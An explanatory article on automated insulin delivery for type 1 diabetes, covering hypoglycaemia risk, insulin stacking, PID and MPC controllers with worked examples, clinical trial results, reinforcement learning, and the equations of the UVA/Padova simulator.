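# Reinforcement learning for automated insulin delivery and the simulated patients it is trained on

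## What must an automated insulin controller do, and why is low glucose the main danger?

Automated insulin delivery, also called closed loop or artificial pancreas, treats diabetes by using a glucose sensor, a control algorithm and an insulin pump together to set insulin doses. It matters most in type 1 diabetes. The algorithms in commercial systems come mostly from control engineering, but researchers have also tried reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. They train these programs almost entirely on simulated patients, and it is still unclear how well the results carry over to people.

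In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the beta cells of the pancreas, which make insulin. Insulin lets glucose pass from the blood into the tissues and into storage in the liver, so without it glucose builds up in the blood. Type 1 accounts for 5–10% of all diabetes, according to ADA and EASD's *The management of type 1 diabetes in adults* (2025), a consultation draft from the American and European diabetes associations. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2026) reports that about 9.5 million people were living with type 1 in 2025 and that doctors diagnosed another 500,000 that year. People with type 1 need insulin every day to survive, and either a person or an automated controller has to decide the dose.

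### The devices, and what the user still does

A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) is a small sensor under the skin that reports glucose, typically every five minutes. The pump delivers rapid-acting insulin under the skin, both as basal insulin, a steady background supply, and as boluses, larger single doses for meals or to correct high readings. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* (Bequette, Cameron and colleagues, 2016) gives a typical basal rate of 1 unit an hour and a bolus of perhaps 15 units for a large meal, so one meal can require as much insulin as 15 hours of basal delivery.

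A hybrid closed loop adjusts insulin automatically but relies on the user to announce meals, usually by entering the carbohydrate and taking a bolus before eating. A fully closed loop needs no announcements or dosing by the user. Current systems still rely on announcements, according to Isaacs (2026), who describes a new consensus framework from the charity Breakthrough T1D in *Diabetes Dialogue*. Under that framework, a fully closed loop must work without mandatory meal or activity announcements. Glucose must be below 54 mg/dL less than 1% of the time and between 70 and 140 mg/dL more than 50% of the time. For higher classes of system, the second threshold rises to 70% or 90%.

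Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, summarises a feasibility study of the MiniMed Vivera algorithm with and without meal announcements in 24 adults with type 1 diabetes. Their glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 82.3% of the time in the three weeks when they announced every meal, and for 73.8% in the three weeks when they announced none, a difference of about two hours a day. Time below 54 mg/dL stayed at 0.2–0.3% throughout, so the lost time in range was probably spent with high glucose rather than dangerously low glucose. The participants already had tight control (about 83% of time in the same range on their previous system), and nobody has yet tested the algorithm in people whose glucose usually runs higher.

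### Slow insulin, fast meals, a late sensor

A healthy pancreas releases insulin into the bloodstream within minutes and stops when glucose falls. A pump cannot match this because it delivers insulin under the skin, where rapid-acting insulin begins to work after 10–15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours, according to Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*. The average time to peak effect in adults who used a closed loop for twelve weeks is consistent with this range, estimated at 79 minutes in *Faster insulin action is associated with improved glycaemic outcomes*. *Efficacy and safety of the artificial pancreas in the paediatric population* reports that insulin can keep lowering glucose for up to four or five hours and connects this with late lows after a meal bolus.

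The controller also cannot take insulin back. It can only withhold the basal supply. At a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, the pump would have to stay off for three hours to offset an overdose of 3 units, and withholding each unit would affect glucose only after about an hour. By then the person's glucose may already be low. Experimental dual-hormone systems can also give glucagon, which raises glucose. With insulin alone, the only fast remedy is for the person to eat sugar.

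Meals raise glucose faster than insulin can lower it. A controller that waits for glucose to rise before dosing is already most of an hour late, which is the main reason hybrid systems still rely on a bolus before the meal. Meal size alone doesn't determine the dose, because two meals with the same carbohydrate can raise glucose on different schedules. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues add that fat and protein can delay or prolong the rise. Exercise and illness also change how strongly insulin acts, so a dose that is right one day can be too much the next.

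The controller's glucose reading is also out of date. A CGM measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind glucose in the blood. Bequette and colleagues put this lag at 5–10 minutes and add a similar delay for filtering and other signal processing. The lag hardly matters when glucose is steady. But if glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, a sensor ten minutes behind shows 85 mg/dL when blood glucose is already at 65, and the low-glucose alarm does not sound. *Expanding the horizon of continuous glucose monitoring* describes this situation and notes that software can give an earlier warning by forecasting the trend.

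Sensor errors can also look like real changes in glucose. When a sleeper rolls onto the sensor, the pressure lowers the reading, which then climbs steeply once the pressure is gone. Bequette and colleagues warn that a controller can mistake that climb for a meal and give insulin for food the person hasn't eaten.

### Insulin stacking

These delays combine into an error that any dosing rule has to avoid. Take a person with a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, meaning that one unit of insulin eventually lowers glucose by about 50 mg/dL. The target is 100 and the sensor reads 200. The correct dose is

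(200 − 100) / 50 = 2 units.

Thirty minutes later the sensor still reads close to 200, because the insulin is well short of its peak. A controller that uses only the reading repeats the calculation and gives 2 more units. The pump has now delivered 4 units, enough by this calculation to lower glucose by 200 mg/dL, from 200 to zero. In a real person, glucose would stop following the calculation before it reached zero, because the body resists a fall and somebody would usually give sugar. But by the same calculation, glucose passes 70 mg/dL with 1.4 of the 4 units still to act.

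Clinicians call this insulin stacking. The standard protection is to keep a running estimate of insulin on board, the insulin already given that has yet to act, and subtract it from each new dose. In the example, the dose calculated from the second reading is again 2 units, but nearly 2 are still on board, so the new dose is close to zero. The estimate relies on an assumed absorption curve, but absorption varies between people. Subtracting too much also withholds insulin the person needs if the reading has stayed high because they ate something.

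Stacking is a particular problem for a learning system because the harmful dose looks harmless for the first hour. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) therefore scores each dose in its simulator by the glucose predicted over the next two hours rather than by the next reading.

### Why lows come first

A controller can give too little insulin or too much. Too little lets glucose rise, and high glucose damages the eyes, kidneys and blood vessels over years, but the controller can correct this error by giving more insulin. Too much can cause severe hypoglycaemia within hours of a single wrong dose. Severe hypoglycaemia can lead to stupor, unconsciousness and even death (Kovatchev, 2012, *Diabetes Technology*).

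Type 1 diabetes also impairs the body's own defences against low glucose. In a healthy person, falling glucose first shuts down insulin production, then triggers the release of glucagon and adrenaline, and then causes symptoms that prompt the person to eat. In type 1 diabetes, each episode of low glucose can weaken these defences further, a cycle Kovatchev calls hypoglycaemia-associated autonomic failure. Severe lows are also hard to predict from a patient's record. The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, a large American study, showed that intensive insulin treatment reduces long-term complications but can raise the risk of severe hypoglycaemia. In that trial, known variables, including HbA1c (a blood test reflecting average glucose over two to three months), predicted only about 8% of severe episodes.

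A controller that is too cautious with insulin is also dangerous. If the pump delivers too little for long enough, for instance because its tubing has failed, the person can develop ketoacidosis, which is also an emergency. Even moderately high glucose does harm over time. *Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation* (Battelino, Danne and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of data from the same American trial, in which each loss of 10 percentage points of time in range was associated with a 64% higher hazard of worsening eye disease. So the controller has to bring average glucose down as far as it can without causing lows.

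### How to score a controller

In 2019, an international panel of clinicians, researchers and people with diabetes agreed on glucose targets (Battelino et al.). The panel recommended using 14 days of sensor data to judge whether a person meets them.

| Measure | Definition | Target for most adults |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | Share of time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | Above 70% (16 h 48 min a day) |
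| Time below range | Share of time below 70 mg/dL | Below 4% (about 1 h a day) |
| Clinically serious lows | Share of time below 54 mg/dL | Below 1% (about 15 min a day) |
| Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean | 36% or less |

For older people and others at high risk, the panel accepted less time in range in exchange for safety. Its targets for them were more than 50% of time in range and less than 1% below 70 mg/dL. For everyone, the panel prioritized reducing time below range to the target over improving the other figures. By that standard, a controller gets worse if it raises time in range from 70% to 80% while time below range rises from 2% to 6%.

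The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean. A mean of 150 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 54 mg/dL give a coefficient of exactly 36%, which is the limit, and put the hypoglycaemia threshold of 70 mg/dL only about one and a half standard deviations below the mean. Lowering the mean without first reducing the variation pushes more readings below 70 mg/dL.

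The targets are based more on expert judgement than on long trials. When the panel met, nobody had run long-term studies to test whether meeting the targets prevents complications, and the panel based the type 1 targets partly on what hybrid closed-loop systems could already achieve.

Time below range also has a technical weakness: a minute at 69 mg/dL counts the same as a minute at 45. Kovatchev's risk function replaces the hard boundary with a penalty that grows with distance from a safe centre. For a glucose value G in mg/dL,

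r(G) = 10 · f(G)², where f(G) = 1.509 · [(ln G)^1.084 − 5.381].

The logarithm and its exponent stretch the narrow low end of the glucose scale and compress the wide high end, so f runs about equally far below and above zero. The risk is ten times the square of f, so it rises in both directions. At 70 mg/dL, the natural logarithm is 4.248, which becomes 4.797 when raised to the power 1.084. Subtracting 5.381 and multiplying by 1.509 gives an f of −0.881 and a risk of 7.8. The risk is almost the same at the other end of the target range, 180 mg/dL, where it is 7.7. It is 22.5 at 50 mg/dL and 22.4 at 250 mg/dL. It is zero at 112.5 mg/dL and reaches 100 at the extremes of 20 and 600 mg/dL.

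A drop of 20 mg/dL, from 70 to 50, thus adds as much risk as a rise of 70 mg/dL, from 180 to 250. This makes the function well suited to a controller's objective, and researchers often average it over many readings into a risk index. But 50 and 250 get the same score, even though a person at 50 may need help within minutes and a person at 250 generally does not. Designers who want lows to count for more have to add the extra weight themselves, as Kwon and colleagues do by penalising low glucose more strongly than high.

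### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning finds a dosing rule without anyone writing it by hand. The rule, or policy, maps inputs such as recent sensor readings and insulin on board to an insulin dose. After each dose, the training program computes a reward, a number that is high when glucose stays near a safe level and low when it strays, and adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues observe that this suits insulin dosing because every dose affects the glucose that later doses must manage. But the program identifies bad doses by trying them, and it tries many early in training. In a person, such a dose could cause a seizure or coma, and the insulin could not be removed once it was under the skin. Kwon and colleagues consider even retraining an existing policy this way on patients ethically unacceptable. Researchers therefore run the trials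 on simulated patients, mainly those of the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepted in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop control.

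## How do the PID and MPC controllers now in use work, and how well?

A learned policy has to compete with the controllers already running in commercial pumps, most of which use either proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control or model predictive control (MPC). A PID controller calculates the dose from the current difference between glucose and its target, the accumulated sum of that difference, and its rate of change. An MPC controller uses a model to forecast glucose under different dose sequences and picks the sequence with the best forecast. *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* lists a third family, fuzzy logic, which uses rules to imitate the decisions of diabetes clinicians.

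### The three terms of PID

A PID controller starts from the error e(t) = G(t) − G*, the gap between measured glucose G and the target G*. Kushner, Bequette and colleagues (2019), in *Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems*, give the insulin rate u as

u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(s) ds + Kd · de(t)/dt.

The gains Kp, Ki and Kd weight the proportional, integral and derivative terms. The proportional term responds to how high glucose is now. The derivative term increases insulin while glucose rises and reduces it while glucose falls, so the controller reacts before glucose is far from its target.

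The integral term adds up all past errors to find the right basal rate. If glucose stays slightly above target all night, the proportional term gives the same small, inadequate response at every reading, while the integral term keeps growing until the pump delivers enough insulin. Once glucose settles at the target, the other two terms are zero and the integral term alone sets the basal rate.

The formula can also produce a negative rate, which no insulin pump can deliver, so the controller limits the result to between zero and a fixed maximum. Engineers usually set the gains using an average model of how glucose responds to insulin, then scale them to the person's total daily insulin (Dalla Libera, Toffanin and colleagues, 2023, *In silico design and validation of a time-varying PID controller*). Someone who needs little insulin in a day is probably sensitive to it and gets lower gains.

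### Why the integral overdoses after a meal

In this example, which uses invented numbers throughout, a person has a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit and a target of 100 mg/dL. The person eats a lunch of about 70 g of carbohydrate without announcing it to the controller, and the sensor shows the following.

| Minutes after lunch | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 |
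|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 100 | 140 | 200 | 220 | 190 | 160 |

At 150 minutes, glucose is 60 mg/dL above target and falling by 1 mg/dL a minute. If Kp is 0.02 units an hour per mg/dL and Kd is 1.2 units an hour for each mg/dL per minute, the proportional term is 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 units an hour and the derivative term is 1.2 × (−1) = −1.2 units an hour, so they cancel.

That leaves the integral term. The area between the glucose curve and the target since lunch is 11,400 mg/dL-minutes. If Ki adds 1 unit an hour for every 7,500 mg/dL-minutes, lunch has added 1.5 units an hour to the 1.0 that the integral term was already supplying as basal insulin. The controller therefore sets the pump to 2.5 units an hour, even though glucose is falling.

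With these gains, the pump has already given about 7 units above basal since lunch. Suppose 3 of them have yet to act, which will lower glucose by 150 mg/dL, and the food still in the gut will raise it by 90. On basal insulin alone, glucose would settle at 160 + 90 − 150 = 100, which is the target. Running the pump at 2.5 units per hour for an hour would add 1.5 unneeded units, enough to lower glucose by another 75 mg/dL and cause a dangerous low.

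Engineers call this integrator windup. The integral starts to shrink only once glucose is below target, and cancelling the 11,400 would take more than six hours at 70 mg/dL. One way to limit windup is to freeze the integral when glucose is high. Dalla Libera and colleagues do this above 140 mg/dL, reasoning that such readings mostly reflect a meal and are a poor guide to the basal rate. With this rule, the integral in the example would have stopped growing after half an hour and added 0.08 units an hour instead of 1.5. They tested their controller only on simulated patients who received insulin into the abdominal cavity, where it acts much faster than under the skin.

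### Insulin feedback

Freezing the integral doesn't solve the whole problem, because the proportional and derivative terms also ignore insulin that has yet to act. Insulin feedback deals with this directly. At each five-minute step the controller updates an estimate Ip of insulin on board, using the insulin delivered since the last step, id, and its own two previous estimates:

Ip(t) = K0 · id(t−5) + K1 · Ip(t−5) + K2 · Ip(t−10).

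It then subtracts γ · Ip from the PID sum, where γ sets the strength of the feedback. In the example, Ip is 3 units, counting only insulin above basal. With γ at 0.5 units an hour per unit, the controller subtracts 1.5 from 2.5 units an hour and returns to the basal rate of 1.0.

Small experiments in people support the idea. Four people each spent 24 hours on PID alone and 24 hours on PID with insulin feedback, eating the same meals without boluses. Glucose fell below 60 mg/dL eight times on PID alone and never with feedback. Average glucose was higher with feedback, at 153 mg/dL against 133, though the researchers thought a difference in how they had set the gain might explain this. Feedback would probably raise glucose somewhat in any case, because it also holds back insulin while a meal is still raising glucose.

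Insulin feedback didn't fully solve the problem. In *The effect of insulin feedback on closed loop glucose control* (2011), eight adults used a controller with insulin feedback for about 30 hours. The estimated insulin levels tracked the measured ones well (a correlation of 0.86), but three of them still needed extra carbohydrate after breakfast on the second day.

### One step of MPC on the same trace

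An MPC controller first estimates what it can't measure, such as the insulin still under the skin and the food still in the gut. It often uses a Kalman filter, which combines the model's prediction with each noisy sensor reading. Suppose that at 150 minutes the filter correctly estimates that glucose is 160 mg/dL and falling, that 3 units of insulin above basal have yet to act, and that the remaining food will raise glucose by 90 mg/dL.

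Next, the controller forecasts glucose for different doses. Real controllers plan a sequence of doses, but this simplified one sets a single rate for the next hour and then returns to basal. In its model, each extra unit spread over that hour lowers glucose by 4 mg/dL after one hour, 24 after two, 40 after three and 50 after four. The controller scores each forecast by adding up the squared differences between predicted glucose and 100 mg/dL.

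| Rate for the next hour | Forecast after 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours (mg/dL) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units (pump off) | 126, 132, 143, 151 | 6,150 |
| 1.0 unit (basal) | 122, 108, 103, 101 | 558 |
| 2.5 units (PID without feedback) | 116, 72, 43, 26 | 9,765 |

The cost is lowest at about 1.1 units an hour. The controller delivers only the first five minutes of this plan, about 0.09 units, then takes a new reading and plans again. This lets it correct a poor forecast before it has delivered most of the planned insulin.

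Clinical controllers use longer versions of the same calculation. Kushner and colleagues describe an early one by Roman Hovorka's group, which chose the doses that minimised

Σ [ŷ(t+i) − y(t+i)]² + (1/k) · Σ [u(t+i) − u(t+i−1)]², with 0 ≤ u ≤ u_max.

Here ŷ is forecast glucose, y is the desired path back to target, and u is the insulin rate. The first sum penalises missing the path and the second penalises abrupt changes in insulin, so a larger k makes the controller more aggressive. The forecast covered four hours in sixteen 15-minute steps. The desired path fell gradually when glucose was high and rose steeply when it was low. The group tested the controller on 15 people overnight, several hours after their last meal, so the trials did not test how well it controls glucose around meals.

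One practical advantage of MPC is that it takes the limits on u into account while it plans, whereas PID calculates a dose and then cuts it down if it is too large. Designers can also change MPC's objective. Zone MPC penalises only glucose forecasts outside a range such as 80–140 mg/dL, so the controller does not react to small errors. Another version, from Bequette and colleagues, limits the forecast probability of a low, for example to a 2.5% chance of glucose falling below 100 mg/dL.

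In the worked example, PID with insulin feedback and MPC set almost the same dose, 1.0 and 1.1 units an hour. But MPC depends much more on its model. If the filter had missed the food still in the gut, the forecast would have settled near 10 mg/dL, the controller would have switched the pump off, and glucose would have climbed. Announcing a meal gives the controller this information. Kushner and colleagues also describe a three-day hotel study of the probabilistic controller in six adults and four adolescents. Glucose over the four hours after a meal averaged 141 mg/dL with announcements and 198 without.

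### Which pumps use which

Medtronic's first hybrid closed-loop system, the MiniMed 670G, used a PID controller. Kushner and colleagues trace that controller to the PID design of Garry Steil and colleagues. *Automated hybrid closed loop control with a proportional integral derivative based system*, a small hotel study of Medtronic's hybrid system, describes the algorithm as PID with insulin feedback.

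*The CRUMB study* (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues, 2026) classes the MiniMed 780G, the successor to the 670G, as PID, while Fierce Biotech's *ADA* describes Medtronic's upgrade of the 670G algorithm as "fuzzy logic". Both descriptions could be partly right, since a manufacturer can combine a PID core with rule-based correction doses.

Tandem's Control-IQ is harder to classify. Lo Presti and colleagues call it MPC. According to the FDA-authorised intended use, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN190034* (2019), it adjusts basal insulin using sensor readings and predicted glucose, and gives a correction bolus when it predicts that glucose will pass a threshold. This description shows that Control-IQ forecasts glucose, but not that it searches for the best dose sequence, which is the defining feature of MPC.

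Insulet, which makes the Omnipod pump, licensed an MPC algorithm for future development from the team behind the main head-to-head trial of MPC and PID, according to the team's reply to a critic, *Response to Comment on Pinsker et al*. The licence doesn't show how much of that algorithm ended up in a product. Manufacturers keep the details of their algorithms secret, so outsiders often know only the general type, such as PID or MPC.

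### MPC against PID in the same people

That head-to-head trial compared the two methods in 20 adults with type 1 diabetes. Each person used both controllers, in random order, in supervised sessions of 27.5 hours. They ate a 65 g dinner and a 50 g breakfast with boluses, and then a 65 g lunch that nobody announced to the controller. (Harvard SEAS (2016) gives the number of participants as 30, which includes ten from an earlier pilot.)

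| Result in 20 adults | MPC | PID |
|---|---|---|
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 74.4% | 63.7% |
| Mean glucose, whole session | 138 mg/dL | 160 mg/dL |
| Mean glucose, five hours after the unannounced lunch | 181 mg/dL | 220 mg/dL |

The difference in time in range was almost three hours per session, and all three differences were statistically significant. MPC lowered average glucose, and time below 70 mg/dL didn't differ significantly between the controllers. But 20 people spent only about a day on each controller, which is too little data to reveal a modest difference in lows, let alone in severe lows. The *Response* reports that both controllers gave the same total amount of insulin, so MPC did better by timing it differently.

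According to *An overview of advancements in closed-loop artificial pancreas system*, Steil objected that the result couldn't be extended to every PID algorithm. The trial team agreed that both methods come in many variants. It had deliberately used fairly generic versions, adding only insulin feedback to PID and an insulin-on-board limit to MPC. The trial is therefore a fair comparison of the two basic methods but a weaker guide to commercial products. Two members of the team were receiving royalties on patents for the MPC algorithm.

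The team had tuned both controllers, which were standard designs, on the UVA/Padova simulator under identical conditions. PID did slightly better on the simulated patients, with more time in range and lower glucose peaks, though the difference was not significant. MPC did clearly better in people, so the simulator had not predicted which controller would work better.

More human evidence comes from a meta-analysis of outpatient trials, *Effectiveness and safety of a model predictive control (MPC) algorithm*. It found that MPC systems added 12.6 percentage points of time in range compared with conventional insulin therapy, while PID systems added 9.6. The confidence interval for PID ran from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 22.9, which is far too wide to rank the two controllers.

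Lo Presti and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They gave 20 adolescents breakfasts with 30 g of carbohydrate, sometimes without announcing them. Two hours after an unannounced breakfast, glucose had risen by an average of 56 mg/dL in users of the 780G and 87 mg/dL in users of Control-IQ. When breakfast was announced, the rises did not differ significantly. But the participants, ten per system, were using their own devices, and the two groups wore different sensors. The published p-values also match a calculation that treats every meal as an independent observation, although each person ate twelve. The result may reflect differences between these two products, or between the people who used them, more than the difference between PID and MPC.

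### Six months at home

The strongest evidence for a commercial system comes from a trial by Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019). They randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 to 71, to six months with either Control-IQ or a sensor-augmented pump (a pump and a CGM without automated dosing). The FDA based its authorisation of Control-IQ on this trial, as Muoio reported in MobiHealthNews.

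| Result over six months in people | Control-IQ (112) | Sensor-augmented pump (56) |
|---|---|---|
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 71% (61% before the trial) | 59% (59% before the trial) |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.58% | 2.25% |
| Time below 54 mg/dL | 0.29% | 0.35% |
| HbA1c at 26 weeks | 7.06% | 7.39% |

After adjustment for baseline differences, Control-IQ users spent 2.6 more hours a day in range (11 percentage points) and 13 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL. The advantage was largest late at night, when there are usually no meals to handle and the algorithm aims for a lower glucose level. At 5 a.m., the median time in range was 89% with Control-IQ and 62% without it. Still, Control-IQ users' average time in range was 71%, barely above the recommended 70%, and individual results varied widely, so many of them must have missed that target.

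Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia. One person using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis after the pump's infusion set failed. Brown and colleagues recorded 17 adverse events in the Control-IQ group and 2 in the other. Most involved high glucose or ketones after infusion set failures. The researchers suspected that much of the difference between the groups came from stricter reporting for an experimental pump.

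During the trial, in March 2019, the researchers discovered a software fault that could make Control-IQ wrongly stop insulin for up to several hours or give an erroneous bolus when delivery restarted. They suspended automated dosing for 33 participants for up to four weeks, until an update was ready. The fault caused no serious harm, but it shows that implementation errors can make a sound control law fail.

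When they enrolled, 79% of the participants already used a pump and 70% a CGM, higher rates than among people with type 1 diabetes generally. The comparison pumps also lacked a feature, available on some pumps by then, that suspends insulin when it predicts a low. The advantage in time below range might have been smaller against pumps with that feature. The FDA cleared a newer version, Control-IQ+, in April 2026, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026).

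People using a current controller at home for six months spent 71% of the time in range and under 2% below 70 mg/dL. A learned controller that relies on meal announcements has to improve on these figures.

### Without meal announcements in 2026

Several companies are now trying to remove the need for users to announce meals. Insulet has tested a fully closed loop in 24 people, according to MedTech Dive. With the final version of the algorithm and no bolus insulin, they spent an average of 68% of the time in range. Median time below range was 0.14%, about two minutes a day, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis.

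But these participants had type 2 diabetes. People with type 2 usually still make some insulin, and their main problem is a weak response to it. An extra unit therefore tends to lower their glucose less than it would in someone with type 1, and their bodies can cut their own insulin production when glucose falls. We therefore can't assume that people with type 1 would spend as little time below range. Insulet planned to start its pivotal trial in 2026 and launch the system in 2028.

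The MiniMed Vivera trial is more relevant here because all its participants had type 1 diabetes. Without announcing meals, they spent slightly more time in range than Control-IQ users who announced them, but their glucose was much better controlled at the start. Bellini reports that participants spent 76.7% of their time in range in a third phase, when announcing meals was optional. The algorithm needs only the person's total daily insulin to start, with no initial period of manual dosing.

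MiniMed designed Vivera on a simulator with about 20,000 virtual patients, according to a June 2026 article in MedTech Dive. Reinforcement learning is therefore not the only approach that relies on simulation. After the simulations, the company ran the feasibility trial in people and then began a pivotal trial, which was about halfway to full enrolment in June.

In people like these, a learned controller that works without announcements would have to match roughly 74% of time in range, with 0.2–0.3% below 54 mg/dL. Results can be very different in people whose glucose usually runs high. In a 12-week study of another system that needs no carbohydrate announcements, 32 people with type 1 diabetes went from 37.7% of time in range on their usual treatment to 55.9% on the new system. This was a larger improvement than in the Control-IQ trial, but still well short of the 70% target.

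## What is the UVA/Padova simulator, and what did the FDA accept?

The UVA/Padova simulator is a computer model of type 1 diabetes from the universities of Virginia and Padova. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (2009), by its developers Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, describes a cohort of 300 simulated patients and models of the glucose sensor and insulin pump. The controller receives a simulated sensor reading and returns a dose, as it would with a real patient, and the software calculates how glucose changes.

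People often call the simulator "FDA-approved", but what the FDA accepted in 2008 was much narrower than that.

### From the stomach to the blood

The model divides the body into compartments, each holding some amount of glucose or insulin, and uses differential equations to calculate how fast each amount changes. *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (Visentin, 2016) gives the 2008 equations in full.

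A meal containing D milligrams of carbohydrate starts as solid food in the stomach (Q1), turns to liquid (Q2) and moves into the gut (Qgut):

dQ1/dt = −kgri · Q1, with Q1 = D at the start

dQ2/dt = kgri · Q1 − kempt · Q2

dQgut/dt = kempt · Q2 − kabs · Qgut

The three rates, all per minute, are for grinding (kgri), stomach emptying (kempt) and absorption (kabs). At a rate of 0.04 per minute, about 4% of the contents move on each minute and half have gone after 17 minutes. Glucose enters the blood at the rate

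Ra = f · kabs · Qgut / BW,

where BW is body weight in kilograms and f is the fraction of absorbed glucose that reaches the blood. Ra is in milligrams per kilogram per minute.

The emptying rate changes during the meal. If Q is everything still in the stomach (Q1 + Q2),

kempt = kmin + ½ · (kmax − kmin) · {tanh[α(Q − b·D)] − tanh[β(Q − c·D)] + 2}.

The function tanh switches from −1 to +1 as its argument passes zero, and α and β set how sharply it switches. When the stomach is full, both terms are close to +1 and cancel, so the rate is kmax. Once the contents drop below the fraction b of the meal, the first term becomes −1 and the rate falls to kmin. Below the smaller fraction c, the second term switches too and the rate returns to kmax. The stomach therefore empties quickly at first, slowly in the middle and quickly again at the end.

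### Glucose in plasma and tissue

The model tracks two stores of glucose, both in milligrams per kilogram. Gp is the glucose in plasma and in tissues that exchange glucose with it quickly. Gt is the glucose in tissues that exchange glucose more slowly, such as muscle and fat.

dGp/dt = EGP + Ra − Uii − E − k1 · Gp + k2 · Gt

dGt/dt = −Uid + k1 · Gp − k2 · Gt

The rate constants k1 and k2 set how fast glucose moves between the two stores. EGP is endogenous glucose production, the glucose that the liver and kidneys make. Uii is the constant amount that the brain and red blood cells use without needing insulin, and E is the glucose lost in urine, which is zero until plasma glucose passes a threshold. Uid is the amount that muscle and fat take up in response to insulin. Dividing Gp by a distribution volume, VG, gives the plasma concentration G in mg/dL.

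### Insulin absorption and action

The original model described healthy people, so it included insulin from the pancreas. For type 1 diabetes, the developers replaced this with insulin from a pump. Some of the pumped insulin is in clumps of molecules (Isc1), which break up into single molecules (Isc2) that pass into the blood:

dIsc1/dt = u − (kd + ka1) · Isc1

dIsc2/dt = kd · Isc1 − ka2 · Isc2

Here u is the pump's delivery rate, kd is the rate at which clumps break up, and ka1 and ka2 are the rates at which clumps and single molecules enter the blood. Two more equations describe how insulin moves between plasma and liver and how it is removed from both, which gives the plasma insulin concentration I.

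Insulin lowers glucose in two ways. It reduces production by the liver and increases uptake by muscle and fat:

EGP = kp1 − kp2 · Gp − kp3 · XL

Uid = (Vm0 + Vmx · X) · Gt / (Km0 + Gt)

In the first equation, kp1 is production extrapolated to zero glucose and zero insulin, and kp2 and kp3 set how strongly glucose and insulin suppress production. In the second, Vm0 sets uptake at basal insulin, Vmx sets how strongly insulin above the basal level increases uptake, and Km0 sets how soon uptake levels off as tissue glucose rises. Visentin names kp3 and Vmx, the two insulin sensitivities, as the most important of the model's 26 free parameters.

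Neither equation uses plasma insulin directly. X and XL are delayed versions of it. For muscle and fat,

dX/dt = p2U · (I − Ib − X),

where Ib is basal plasma insulin and p2U is the rate at which the effect catches up with the concentration. The liver signal XL passes through two such delays in a row, each with rate ki.

### One meal and one bolus

In this example, a 70 kg person eats 50 g of carbohydrate and receives a 5-unit bolus at the same moment. When Visentin fitted the model to 47 people with type 1 diabetes, the median values at breakfast were 0.040 for kmax, 0.015 for kmin and 0.13 for kabs. The example uses 0.04 for grinding, 0.13 for absorption and, for simplicity, a constant emptying rate of 0.02. The insulin rates are round illustrative numbers: kd = 0.016, ka1 = 0.002, ka2 = 0.018 and p2U = 0.03. The calculation ignores insulin's short time in plasma.

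| Minutes after the meal and bolus | 30 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate absorbed from the gut | 14% | 42% | 80% | 98% |
| Bolus absorbed from under the skin | 14% | 33% | 66% | 94% |
| Bolus effect on muscle and fat already exerted | 4% | 16% | 49% | 88% |

After an hour, 42% of the carbohydrate has left the gut, but the bolus has exerted only 16% of its effect on muscle and fat, so glucose rises. The gut is fullest after about 45 minutes, when it holds 3.7 g. If f is 0.9 and VG is 1.8 dL/kg, Ra is then 6.2 mg/kg per minute, which would raise plasma glucose by 3.5 mg/dL a minute if none left the plasma. After four hours the meal is almost gone, but 12% of the insulin effect is still to come, so if the bolus was too large, hypoglycemia comes late. The delays in these equations make insulin stacking possible, and a policy trained on the simulator has to learn to allow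 for them.

### The sensor and the pump

The simulated sensor measures glucose under the skin, Gs, which follows plasma glucose with a lag of Ts minutes:

dGs/dt = (G − Gs) / Ts.

The software then adds a calibration error and noise. Each noise value depends partly on the ones before it, because a real sensor that reads too high now will probably still read too high five minutes later. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated three sensors of the time. For one of them, the FreeStyle Navigator, they compared the simulated errors with data from 56 real sensors in 28 people. About 68% of the real errors and 67% of the simulated ones were within 10 mg/dL, and the two distributions did not differ significantly.

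The pump model delivers insulin in small separate steps, as real pumps do, and imitates the OmniPod and the Deltec Cozmo. It also allows tests that would be too dangerous to run on a person, such as one in which a faulty pump emptied its full 300-unit reservoir at its maximum rate. Glucose fell from 110 to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes in a very insulin-sensitive simulated patient, while the same drop took more than two hours in a very insensitive one.

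### Drawing a simulated patient

An in-silico patient is a list of parameter values that make the equations describe one imaginary person. To find realistic values, the developers used data from 204 healthy people who ate a meal containing a tracer, a labelled form of glucose, while receiving two others by infusion. The tracers showed how much glucose came from the meal, how much the body was making and how much the tissues were using. Blood glucose measurements alone can't separate these flows, so very different parameter values could fit the same glucose curve.

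Each of the 204 people provided one set of parameter values. The developers used these sets to calculate the average of each parameter and a covariance matrix, which describes how the parameters vary together. The averages and the matrix define a joint distribution, and each random draw from it is a new simulated patient. Drawing each parameter separately would risk combining values that rarely occur in the same person.

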